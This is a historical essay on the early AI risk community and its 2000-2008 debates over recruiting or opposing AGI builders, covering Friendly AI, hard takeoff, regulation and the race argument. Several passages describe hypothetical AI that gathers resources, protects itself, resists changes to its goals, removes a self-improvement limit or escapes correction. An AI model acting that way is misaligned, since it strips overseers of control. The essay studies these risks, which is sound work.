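# Whether the Early AI Risk Community Should Recruit or Oppose AGI Builders

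## The question and the people who argued about it

The early AI risk community was a loose network of programmers, writers and donors who believed, from about 2000 on, that a machine more intelligent than people could ruin or end human life. Its members gathered around a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, and two online forums, SL4 and LessWrong. Much of their argument was about how to treat the people who were trying to build such a machine. Some members wanted to win them over, join them or fund their work, while others wanted to talk them out of it or publicly call their projects reckless. The Institute's position was awkward because it had also set out to build such a machine.

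The builders' goal is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. "Narrow" AI handles a single task, such as chess. An AGI builder is any person, project or company that sets out to create AGI.

### The Institute, SL4 and LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. They had met on the Extropians mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. By "singularity" they meant the upheaval they expected once something smarter than a human existed. According to an encyclopedia article of the period, *Yudkowsky* (2005), the Institute meant to work out a theory of safe superhuman AI and then implement it as software. Most of its donors were transhumanists and futurists, people who look to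 technology to carry humanity past its present limits. The Institute was tiny. It hired its second full-time employee in March 2004 and raised $35,000 in a fund drive later that year. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

SL4 is slightly older than the Institute. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by "shock level", meaning how far they lay beyond what a listener already knew, and he created the list to discuss ideas at the fourth and most shocking level. In *LIST* (1999), his announcement of an earlier mailing list, he had reported repeated complaints that the Extropians spent too little time on practical matters. He also kept tight control over discussion on SL4, which he called a "topic focus" list, as opposed to a "free speech" one, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM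 EST* (2002). One early member recalls in the memoir *my recollection of how this all got started* that subscribers argued at length over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous if nobody took special care. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the memoirist came to agree, but writes that some "remain unconvinced to this day."

LessWrong opened in February 2009 as a public forum about clear thinking. According to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, the forum's first material was essays that Yudkowsky had written for another blog, and some of its first users came from SL4. According to the same page, Yudkowsky had grown exasperated with how people argued on SL4, so he turned to teaching the habits of mind that he thought AI safety research required. The forum was busiest between 2011 and 2013, when its members also argued hardest about strategy.

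Yudkowsky founded the Institute, created the SL4 mailing list and started the LessWrong forum. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on both SL4 and LessWrong, remarked in *everything-list and the Singularity* that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" LessWrong. Most of the surviving argument therefore took place in venues that one side had set up. Some AGI builders joined in, but many people who disagreed had no reason to.

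### AGI builders in the 2000s

When John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines that think, learn and reason as people do. Building them proved far harder than expected. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), researchers moved towards programs that solve one problem at a time, in which most of the intelligence comes from the programmer. By 2001 several people had separately decided to return to the original aim, and they worked together on a book. Its editor, Ben Goertzel, recalls in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he first wanted to call it "Real AI", but changed his mind and asked his friends for ideas. Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in passing. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) distinguishes its field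 from ordinary AI research by the explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

There were only a few such builders. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were the chief architects of the Novamente AI Engine, according to the publisher's description of their book *Artificial General Intelligence*, and Goertzel ran the software firm behind it. Pei Wang was developing a reasoning system called NARS, and Peter Voss had a company called AGI Inc. Both men took part in the discussion of the book's title, as did Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). Most mainstream AI researchers did not share the builders' outlook, so the builders held their own conferences from 2008 and launched their own journal in 2009, according to Wang's web page *Artificial General Intelligence*.

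The people who worried about AGI and the people trying to build it had more in common than their later quarrels suggest. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for Goertzel's book. By the definition above, the Institute was itself an AGI builder, though it had not yet built anything. Most AI researchers then dismissed the idea that people could create a general machine intelligence within a few decades. Both sides accepted it, but they disagreed about what would happen once it existed.

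### Friendly AI and the hard takeoff

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a superhuman AI designed from the start to have goals that are good for people and to keep those goals as it becomes more capable. In the strict version, benefiting humanity is the top goal, and the AI derives every other goal from it.

The case for concern is that a machine has whatever goals its design produces, and nothing guarantees that they include a regard for human beings. Whatever the goals are, having more resources and staying in operation usually help in reaching them. A very capable machine with a carelessly chosen goal will therefore tend to gather resources and protect itself at people's expense, without any malice. Getting the goals almost right may not be enough. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field's proposals, repeats Yudkowsky's example that an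 AI with most human values but not the value of novelty might fill the solar system with minds that relive one pleasant experience again and again. Some writers rejected the premise. Blay Whitby, for instance, argued that an AGI would have no particular motive to act against people. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AGI could harm people by gathering resources, even without a motive to act against them.

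A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability, driven by an AI that improves itself. Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj reserved the term for a rise that takes months or less, while Sotala and Yampolskiy include rises of up to a few years, since even that might leave a society too little time to react. In a soft takeoff, the rise is slow enough for people to keep working with the machine and correcting it.

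Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff because an AI that could edit itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He argued that evolution had made humans more intelligent without itself changing much, and that people cannot rewrite the workings of their own brains. J. Storrs Hall, another writer on machine intelligence, objected on economic grounds that an AI would do better to work at what it was good at and trade for the rest than to spend its effort improving itself alone. Hall still thought that a whole community of trading AIs might leave humanity behind.

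The worry about speed comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose machines do part of the work of AI research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research runs at most twice as fast when machines do half the work, but up to a hundred times as fast when they do 99 per cent. Progress may look manageable for years and then become unmanageable, which is why Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a soft takeoff can turn into a hard one.

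### Four courses of action

Anyone who accepted this picture could do four things about the builders.

One option was to build the AI themselves. If the first machine to surpass human ability would determine everyone's future, the people who understood the danger should design it. This was the Institute's founding plan, and it required a handful of people to get the theory right and finish before everyone else.

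A second approach was to persuade the builders of the danger so that they would change their designs, research topics or careers. This took few resources, and in the 2000s the audience was small. Its weakness is that convinced researchers may have no good next step. When Dai (2012), in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, looked for better ways to put the case to AI researchers, a reader asked what a convinced researcher was supposed to do next. The field rewards impressive demonstrations, so someone who avoids them ends up in a lesser job, with less influence over the next generation of students.

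One could also work with builders or fund them. Legg suggested an organisation that would treat safe AGI research as a venture capitalist treats start-ups, backing promising teams and dropping any that failed to make progress. A partner sees the design early and can press for changes as a colleague. But money and good standing support capabilities research (work that makes AI more able) as readily as safety research (work that makes it less likely to do harm), and outsiders can find it hard to tell which one a grant has funded.

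The remaining course was to discourage and oppose AGI builders. This could be as mild as withholding help or criticising a project in public, or as strong as seeking legal restrictions. Richard Posner, a judge, proposed a federal board with the power to forbid scientific projects that put human survival at undue risk, and Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty that would require states to regulate or suspend dangerous research. The aim of opposition is relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research because of its dangers. The standard reply is the race argument, that a careful builder who slows down only lets a careless one finish first.

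A group can both support and oppose AGI builders, for example by funding one whose design looks sound and arguing against another's. Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that the proposals they survey are not mutually exclusive and that the best plan may combine several. Differential technological development also combines approaches, since it aims to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

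Other combinations work badly. The clearest example is building the AI while asking others to stop. A reader of Dai's post pointed out that "you all give it up, and let us develop it" would strike any researcher as hypocrisy, and suggested splitting the organisation into a campaigning half and a building half for appearance's sake. The split would improve only appearances. A builder asked to stop would still have to believe that the people asking are both more careful and more competent than he is, which is the point in dispute.

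Helping builders can also conflict with opposing them in a less obvious way. This came up in the discussion under *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a post by Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director. A researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studies large-scale risks, wanted to steer builders towards safer kinds of system and give them useful advice along the way. Others answered that giving builders safety guidelines would make it harder to argue that they should not build AGI at all, and might leave them thinking they had dealt with the problem.

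### Four estimates

Which course looks best depends on four estimates. People in the community disagreed about all of them, and in the 2000s nobody could check.

**How fast would a takeoff be?** If a program reaches human ability and then needs ten years to go far beyond it, its makers can correct it as they go, and a critic who wins them over late has still done some good. If it needs only a week, everyone will have to live with the goals it had at the start of that week, so all the persuading or stopping must happen beforehand. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the point with Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), thought that AGI might make the economy double in months, but saw this mainly as another Industrial Revolution. The Oxford researcher reported that his colleagues put the chance of a hard (fast) takeoff, and of a machine takeover after it, closer to 50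 than to 100 per cent. A slow takeoff does not settle the matter in favour of cooperation, because it leaves time for many competing AGIs, and the least scrupulous ones might win.

**Can safety be added to a finished design?** One of Dai's readers thought it would have to be, since nobody could have designed a secure online bank before the internet existed. On that view, it makes sense to stay on good terms with the builders and have something to offer when their machines begin to work. Yudkowsky thought safety research might show that whole classes of design are fundamentally unsafe. In that case, the only honest advice to a builder who has spent ten years on such a design is to start again, which he is unlikely to do. The community would have to reach builders at the beginning or oppose them.

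People in the community disagreed about which builders were likely to succeed, and their example was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A sceptic on LessWrong cited it as proof that AI takes a huge company. Someone replied that Watson began with two or three people, before IBM saw its promise and committed large resources. If a small project could build AGI, a few dozen conversations might reach everyone who mattered, and the Institute's own plan to build it was at least conceivable. If only a giant firm or an army could, befriending or feuding with Goertzel would change little except the Institute's reputation.

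Warnings about the danger of AGI may also advertise its power. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that AGI might confer "overwhelming military, economic, or political power" on the groups that control it. A cautious reader will take that as a warning, but a general or an investor may take it as a reason to start building. If many readers react the second way, loud opposition creates new builders, and raising concerns privately does less harm. Muehlhauser's list of open questions included which problems were safe to discuss in public and whether there was such a thing as bad publicity for this cause. Talk of AGI's power might also slow its development. One of Dai's readers recalled that the US National Security Agency had delayed the commercial spread of cryptography a little by classing it as a weapon.

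## The Institute's plan to build AI itself and its first attempts at persuasion, 2000 to 2004

The founders of the Singularity Institute wanted superhuman AI to arrive sooner. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose listed on the Institute's first tax forms was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When Yudkowsky announced its charitable status in 2001, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he wrote that the Singularity Institute would "directly implement the Singularity" by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself and gets better at doing so. He also wrote that it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects.

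### The plan of 2000

Yudkowsky had worked out the reasoning before the Institute existed. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI and thought 2005 would be better. He was in a hurry because he considered nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He wanted a greater-than-human mind in place before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. On this view, delay was dangerous, and anyone who brought AI closer was helping.

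At first he doubted that any single team could write a whole mind, so he proposed an open-source core that volunteers would improve and an industry that would grow up around it, as one had around the Web. The first product would be modest, an AI that helped programmers find errors and maintain software. Companies would adopt it to save money and improve it to make more, and their improvements would go back into the seed AI. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and expected opposition from politicians and a frightened public. If governments regulated AI, he thought his supporters should fight or evade the rules, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

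Within months of the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the document obsolete because he now thought a private research team might build a seed AI with far fewer resources. He no longer needed the industry as a workforce, but he did not see other builders as a threat either. In June 2002 he told the Extropians list that the first seed AI did not have to be the Institute's, since any sufficiently competent group could reach the same result.

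Eugen Leitl, another member of that list, did not trust any human to build such a thing. He favoured a ban on the research and thought people could work out how to enforce it later. Yudkowsky (2002), in *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, answered that enforcement was the whole question. In an early form of the race argument, he wrote that attempts to slow AI down would hold back nonprofits and universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. He demanded a concrete scenario in which slowing down worked, and Leitl admitted that he had none. Yudkowsky had no good answer to Leitl's distrust either, because he told Leitl to turn the problem over to a Friendly AI, which somebody would first have to build.

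Yudkowsky was still far from wanting restraint, as his complaint that month about Ray Kurzweil shows. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, had done much to popularise the Singularity, and Goertzel had defended him for helping people to understand it. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil thought the Singularity inevitable and so did nothing to hasten or steer it. He wanted Kurzweil to urge students into relevant professions or pay for research on modelling the brain.

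### Winning over Ben Goertzel

Goertzel was an obvious person to approach because he was chief technology officer of Webmind, which had its own AI design, and was willing to argue about machine morality on SL4. In *'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) reported in October that the two had exchanged comments and would continue once they had read each other's design papers. As Yudkowsky understood him, Goertzel pictured an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and went on working within the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a hard takeoff, a very fast rise in intelligence, was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. The fallback was shrewd, because a builder who thinks a hard takeoff unlikely can still prepare for it.

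In the same message Yudkowsky gave up on Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who had attended his recent talk on Friendly AI. Minsky had remarked that an AI told to prove the Goldbach conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, might kill everyone to stop them interfering. This is very close to the standard argument for worrying about AI, so Minsky already saw the danger. Yudkowsky's reason was that Minsky had not taken the idea beyond that example and did not seem to want to discuss it.

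Goertzel did want to discuss it, and he posted his side of the exchange on his blog, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001). He accepted that AIs would probably lack human aggression and jealousy, since they would not have evolved among predators and rivals for mates, but he doubted that they would stay friendly. He thought most AIs would find other AIs more interesting than people, and that they would compete for computing power even without any ill will. Yudkowsky objected that evolution requires imperfect copying, and asked why a Friendly AI would allow that. Goertzel answered that an AI that wanted to improve, but was unsure about a change to itself, would make an altered copy and see how the copy did. After many such rounds, friendliness to humans might be "number 5,347 on their priority list". He expected the first AIs that could replicate without human help to be friendly, but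 not the ninety-ninth generation after them.

They also differed over values. Four days earlier, another correspondent had told Goertzel that he was really talking about the end of the human race. Goertzel replied that this was not necessarily so, but that what he valued most in people was intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, which he believed would blossom in other forms of life. He did not see "human-ness itself as a virtue". A warning that AI might displace humanity is less persuasive to a builder who can imagine being content with what replaces it.

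Goertzel still admired Yudkowsky's work. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), an almost 300-page design for a benevolent AI, printed his praise at the front, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. By then the argument had begun to affect his own plans. At Yudkowsky's request, he agreed to describe the goal system of his newer design, Novamente, and in March 2002 he posted a draft passage on SL4 (Goertzel 2002, *Novamente goal system*). Yudkowsky advised ranking goals in a strict hierarchy with friendliness at the top. Novamente did not do this, but its programmers could get much the same effect by keeping a goal called MaximizeFriendliness constantly active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as means to it.

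Goertzel did not think this would be enough. If the AI made a small mistake while rewriting itself and became slightly worse at judging what is friendly, it would plan its next revision with that poorer judgement, and the errors might compound. Ordering it never to change its idea of friendliness would not help much, because the meaning of each concept in such a mind depends on all the others, and those would change. He suggested that regular contact with friendly people might hold the concept steady, as it does in human cultures, though he admitted that nobody could show it would work. Yudkowsky's intuition was that an AI clever enough to rewrite itself would make too few errors for this to matter, but neither man had a system on which to test the question.

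Goertzel conceded most of what Yudkowsky had asked him to about takeoff speed. In a 2002 essay, he called a hard takeoff plausible and wrote that this alone made the morality of AGI more urgent. By May 2003 he expected a "semi-hard" takeoff. He took the danger seriously and made room for friendliness in his design, but he kept building it.

Yudkowsky in turn wrote a chapter for Goertzel's book on AGI, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", and announced a draft on SL4 in April 2002. The chapter presents a theory of how to build a general intelligence, and the Institute later derived the architecture for its own AI from it. At the time, he evidently did not think it reckless to publish such a theory among people who meant to use one.

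### Advice to builders, and no regulation

*Creating Friendly AI* also sets out what the Institute would ask of other AI builders. Yudkowsky did not ask companies to stop, and he set them a lower standard than the Institute's own. The Institute intended its AI to surpass people, so it would put in every safeguard it could, long before the AI needed it. A company that seriously expected its AI to surpass people should stay one step ahead, adding each safeguard before the AI needed it. For example, before an AI became able to resist changes to its goals, its makers should have built it to treat those goals as possibly mistaken and their corrections as evidence about the right ones. In teaching the AI morality, a company could settle for the tenth of the work that brought nine tenths of the benefit.

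One safeguard recommended for every self-improving program, however primitive, was a counter of the program's improvements to itself. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, the counter should halt self-improvement and alert the programmers after 50,000 without human review, and save the program and shut it down after 51,000. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift. The counter would miss a takeoff that came from a few very good improvements, and a program that could edit its own code might remove the counter by accident. But it took almost no effort to add, and even a builder who expected no takeoff might want one when leaving a program to run overnight.

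The Institute also hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other projects. This person would see all the Institute's safety research but take no part in building its AI, and so could sign the secrecy agreements that companies would require. Yudkowsky, its only expert, could not sign them because he expected to lead the Institute's own AI project. The Institute's plan to build AI was therefore already making it harder to help other projects.

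Yudkowsky called his general policy selective support, which meant speeding up the technology one prefers. He argued that every additional supporter does some good, whereas a ban does nothing until its backers have the power to impose it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 that "we" should give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed and that giving them up was impossible. Computers would keep getting cheaper, so AI would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then small factions, and finally a lone hacker. He thought even a protest campaign would do harm, because the public would condemn Friendly AI along with other AI. He considered a campaign that would attack the researchers rather than the machines, and careless projects slightly more than careful ones, but decided that hoping for protesters to make such distinctions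 "verges on fantasy".

He opposed regulation partly because he expected legislators to choose rules that sounded strong, such as unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and to treat the flexibility that Friendly AI required as a loophole. He also doubted that inspectors could check compliance. He compared the problem to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. Someone who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

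He trusted the builders mainly because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the safety problem. He also thought safety would take perhaps a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would not have to fall behind.

Yudkowsky's own reasoning about computing power weakens this defence. He argued that more powerful computers reduce the intelligence a person needs to build AI but not the intelligence needed to make it friendly, so less able people can build dangerous AI as computers improve. He concluded that Friendly AI should come as early as possible, but the same premises also support inspection. He allowed that a review board would do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, though he feared the damage it would do to the others. More powerful computers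 make such a project more likely every year.

### Bill Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked this position on SL4 and a sister list on AGI in May 2003. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued against relying on the brightest researchers, because they would not be in charge. Wealthy organisations would acquire their ideas through publication, employment or sale, or governments would seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, and their owners would decide what the AIs valued. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought only a public movement could force these owners to protect everyone else, through laws and an agency to enforce them.

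He also found the Institute's guidelines too vague to bind anyone. They used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without strict definitions, and a company could interpret those words to suit itself. The full definition of friendliness required an AI that already understood most of humanity in depth, so until an AI reached that point, the programmers would choose what values it learned from.

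Yudkowsky answered within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He conceded that the theory was incomplete but thought Hibbard had mistaken the danger. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, and the problem is people who do it by accident. He argued that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could as easily give it values fair to everybody, so there was nothing worth fighting over. A company that tried to build an AI devoted to its own profits would instead get a machine that did something its makers had not intended, and everyone would suffer for it. Officials could not prevent this, because they could not tell from a design whether it was safe.

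In his reply he was also much more pessimistic about persuasion than he had been in *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2001 he had offered companies simplified rules, but he changed his mind about his earlier approach in late 2002. By 2003 he wrote that no guidelines he could produce would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them unaided. He would be astonished if he could get the method across even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly, and he saw little hope for those who were "vaguely interested and casually agreeable". He thought it would be impossible to force the method on someone who opposed it.

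Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, though for a different reason: with enough computing power, people might produce an AI without understanding it. But he had no proposal for dealing with the owners of such computers. When Hibbard predicted that wealthy organisations would buy or take the key discoveries, Yudkowsky replied that the Institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale. His answer was honest, but it covered only the choices he controlled, and a rich company might hire other researchers.

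Goertzel thought the two were really arguing about the speed of takeoff, since regulation and careful review could work in a soft takeoff but would be of little use in a hard one. Hibbard largely accepted this. In a long reply later that month, also titled *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, but granted that regulation would come too late if events moved too fast for governments to react. He did not propose immediate regulation, which he thought would only hinder research. He expected the pressure for rules to come when machines began to surprise people with their intelligence.

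He also answered some of the Institute's objections. Designers would have to satisfy inspectors that their systems were safe, as makers of other dangerous products do, so the inspectors would not have to be cleverer than the designers. Secret projects would struggle because they would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could fund safe AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He found it disturbing that some countries might not regulate, and could only hope that the world would be more cooperative by then.

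The Institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. On the list, he argued for rules requiring an AI's learning process to reward human happiness, which machines could soon recognise in faces, voices and body language. That proposal lends some support to Yudkowsky's fear of bad theories becoming law, because a machine rewarded for signs of happiness has an incentive to produce them by the easiest means, whether or not anyone is happy. But Hibbard's argument about ownership does not depend on his theory of values, and Yudkowsky had not refuted it. Hibbard came away thinking that the Institute had contempt for democracy and for ordinary people.

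### Theory first or building first

The Institute's own project had made little progress. According to Timelines, development of Flare, a programming language from the 2000 plan, began in July 2001, and the Institute cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. He was now trying to recruit people to his own team more than to persuade existing builders.

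The Institute announced a stricter rule in its first bulletin, which went out on SL4 in May 2004. In *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004), the new executive director, called Friendly AI theory the cornerstone of the AI project and said it must be "sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin". The Institute would not start anything that carried a major risk to human existence until someone had proved that the result would be good for all humanity. He reported that the framework for the AI itself was close to completion, while the safety theory still needed a great deal of work. If he was right, the Institute was holding back from building something it nearly knew how to build, but it had no working program to support his claim.

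The bulletin still promised the world's first AGI and argued that hastening AI was the way to hasten the Singularity, and it invited programmers to join a team with two confirmed members. But Friendly AI now had to come first. A builder who followed the same rule would have had to stop, because nobody had a finished theory of friendliness, and Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that no list of precautions could replace one.

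Goertzel thought the work should go in the other order. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, February 2004) accurately summarised Yudkowsky's view, including a takeoff that might last only hours or minutes. Goertzel also took the dangers seriously, but he thought people would understand them only through research on AIs that were primitive by later standards and still far ahead of anything that existed then. On this view, if friendliness drifts as a system rewrites itself, someone has to study such a system to find out how. Yudkowsky's objection, which follows from his view of takeoff, is that a system advanced enough to be informative might also be advanced enough to escape correction.

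In December 2004 Goertzel told SL4 about a drive to raise $80,000 for Novamente. The money would pay for a version, due by the end of 2005, that controlled a body in a simulated world and communicated with others there. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) complained that his team had to live off small commercial products and that neither society, nor computer scientists, nor even AI researchers supported the quest for AGI. With his SL4 appeal he posted part of the draft conclusion to his book on Novamente, where he answers four objections from early readers. All four concern whether the design would work, not whether it would be safe.

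## Yudkowsky's case against arguing with builders, 2002 to 2008

Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that he had changed his mind in late 2002 about his earlier approach, but he did not explain why until September 2008, in two posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. By then he had also stopped trying to argue individual builders out of their projects, and he explained that decision in the same posts.

### What changed in late 2002

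In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls asking himself in late 2002 what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done if somebody had built them. He concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone.

Yudkowsky could not blame his mistake on never having heard of the problem, because by 2002 he had already written a book-length design for Friendly AI. He had conceded in argument that an AI could turn out badly, but he did not really believe it. He thought that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that people die in car crashes and still doesn't wear a seat belt. He had also built careful arguments for going full speed ahead despite the chance of a basic error. In late 2002 he saw that nature "was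 allowed to kill" him however good his reasons for taking a risk.

From this he drew a rule not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. The rule puts the burden of proof on the builder. When he told others that their designs would be fatal, they answered that nobody knew the designs could not work. He thought this was like expecting to win a lottery because nobody can prove that your ticket will lose, since only a tiny fraction of possible designs would turn out well for people. Under this rule, being more careful than one's rivals is not enough, because even the most careful project may fall far short of what the problem requires, and everyone would still die.

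A commenter, Samantha Atkins, asked Yudkowsky whether he was waiting for a certainty no human could have. He said he was not. He wanted a precise statement of what friendliness meant and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI would have that property when it started, if its chips worked as designed. He also wanted an account of what the AI would have to prove before it changed its own code. He thought no lower standard would make a person really think about the problem. Nobody could meet this standard in 2008, including the Institute. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) later answered from the builders' side that such a guarantee is probably impossible but builders can still improve the odds.

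Obeying the rule was also embarrassing. People who follow AGI want to see code, Yudkowsky writes, or at least a team that will start coding as soon as it has the money. Someone who says "I'm not ready to write code" looks no different from the billions of people who don't know how to build an AGI. He admits that the embarrassment helped hold him back, partly because he shared the attitude.

Goertzel commented that trying to understand a problem before writing code was just theoretical AI research, which many academics did. Yudkowsky asked him which of them still intended to build an AGI. As far as Yudkowsky could tell, the theorists had given up that goal and now worked on narrow AI. If he was right, a builder who accepted his argument had no respectable position to move to, which made the argument harder to accept.

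### The creationist at the conference

Yudkowsky went on arguing with individual builders for some years, with at least one partial success. One man had been very impressed with evolutionary algorithms, programs that generate many candidate solutions and breed from the ones that score best. Yudkowsky convinced him that no scoring method would produce a friendly AI. The man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this reaction was self-important, and says he had taken care to avoid it himself in 2002.

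At one of the first AGI conferences, Yudkowsky met the head of a funded AGI project inside a major corporation. By his account in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the man had better academic credentials than he did, many more years of experience, a great deal of computing power and probably at least three times his pay. The man was rushing to write code without a theory of how an AI could remain stable while improving itself. People who told Yudkowsky that someone else would build AI first had this kind of man in mind, and so did the journalists who asked him whether there ought to be laws against it. Over lunch Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology, and the man turned out to be a creationist who rejected evolution because of the Bible.

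Yudkowsky did not believe that a creationist could understand thinking well enough to build a mind. He was more struck that nothing had stopped one creationist from running an AGI project. Evidently a person could run such a project without passing any test.

The meeting also changed his view of the other builders. Until then he had measured each of them against the ideal of a person who felt the enormous responsibility of deciding the future of life and tried to live up to it. It makes sense to argue with someone who shares that ideal, because you can show him where he falls short. Yudkowsky now decided that most builders had never held it. In his view, they thought it would be exciting to solve a famous problem, or imagined themselves presenting the first human-level AI to the world, and would take offence if someone told them that the work demanded more of them. A warning about the stakes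 is unlikely to persuade someone who has never thought of his project in those terms.

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had drawn too much from one lunch. Goertzel, who was fairly sure he knew which man Yudkowsky meant, saw no reason a creationist could not solve the scientific and engineering problems of AGI. Another commenter listed outstanding thinkers with strange convictions, including Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA and denied that HIV causes AIDS. Mullis is a good example because his mistake was close to his own field.

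Someone else found it odd that Yudkowsky dismissed celebrated AI researchers' views on how far off human-level AI was, but trusted himself to tell from a short conversation who could never help to build it. He replied that judging people was much easier than predicting when AI would arrive. He also said he had claimed only that such people could not have solved the problem, and that they might still contribute to it. He did concede that a point Robin Hanson had made the day before had force: famous researchers might seem more intelligent to him than obscure ones only because he was using the same superficial signs that had made them famous.

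### Harmless individuals and a dangerous crowd

The creationist was an extreme case. Most people at AGI conferences struck Yudkowsky as ordinary, by which he meant above-average scientists. He rated them higher than the average attendee at a mainstream AI conference he had been to, but well below leading mainstream figures such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig, the director of research at Google. He thought McCarthy had attempted general intelligence in the early days because nobody then knew how hard it was. By 2008, he argued, a researcher of that calibre could see the difficulty and would make a career in narrow AI, so the people still aiming at AGI were mostly those who underestimated it.

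Yudkowsky feared the community of builders as a whole, which he called "the mob", because its members could learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks that worked. He did not think the builders were dangerous individually, and he did not panic when another project promised general intelligence in five years. He compared the community to evolution, which produced human minds without any understanding by keeping its lucky accidents. He rated an average engineer at least six "levels" above evolution, and explained in the comments that he meant roughly a factor of a million, so an engineer might achieve in one year what took evolution a million. A community of engineers that kept and shared its own lucky accidents might therefore also stumble on a general intelligence, with about as little control over what that intelligence wanted.

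He had described a similar danger in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). In his nightmare scenario, the field builds up a public stock of powerful techniques, such as neural networks whose decisions nobody can explain, and these can be combined to produce an AI but not a friendly one. Anyone who wanted a friendly AI would then have to redo thirty years of research.

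If the crowd is the danger, talking one builder out of his project achieves little, because the others still have his results and will carry on without him. This is a better argument against one-to-one persuasion than the creationist story, since it does not depend on anyone's intelligence. But it also suggests asking all the builders to publish less, which Yudkowsky does not do in either post. His own theory of how to build a general intelligence was already in print in Goertzel's book on AGI.

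James Miller, another commenter, thought that fifty ordinary engineers were worth far more than one genius because most useful innovation came from gradual improvement. He suspected that AGI would also arrive through small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine, and he pointed out that Google needed no precise theory of stable self-improvement to make them. Miller meant this as reassurance, but it was very close to what Yudkowsky feared.

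### The race argument

Builders who heard the case for Friendly AI often answered with the race argument. They said that safety work takes time, and that some rivals would skip it and finish first. If the first powerful AI would decide everyone's future, they argued, a careful builder should keep going at full speed and take only the precautions that did not delay him.

Yudkowsky had used the argument himself, for example against Leitl in 2002, but in 2008 he questioned the motive behind it. He thought builders could easily picture a rival's triumph in the newspapers, or their own company running out of money. He suspected that they could not picture their own mistake killing six billion people in the same way, and so feared only losing the race. He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking.

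The argument could be sound even if he guessed the motive correctly. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote an academic model of AI races, commented that it can be right to cut back on precautions because a rival is more reckless. He thought the reasoning failed when people used it in a biased way.

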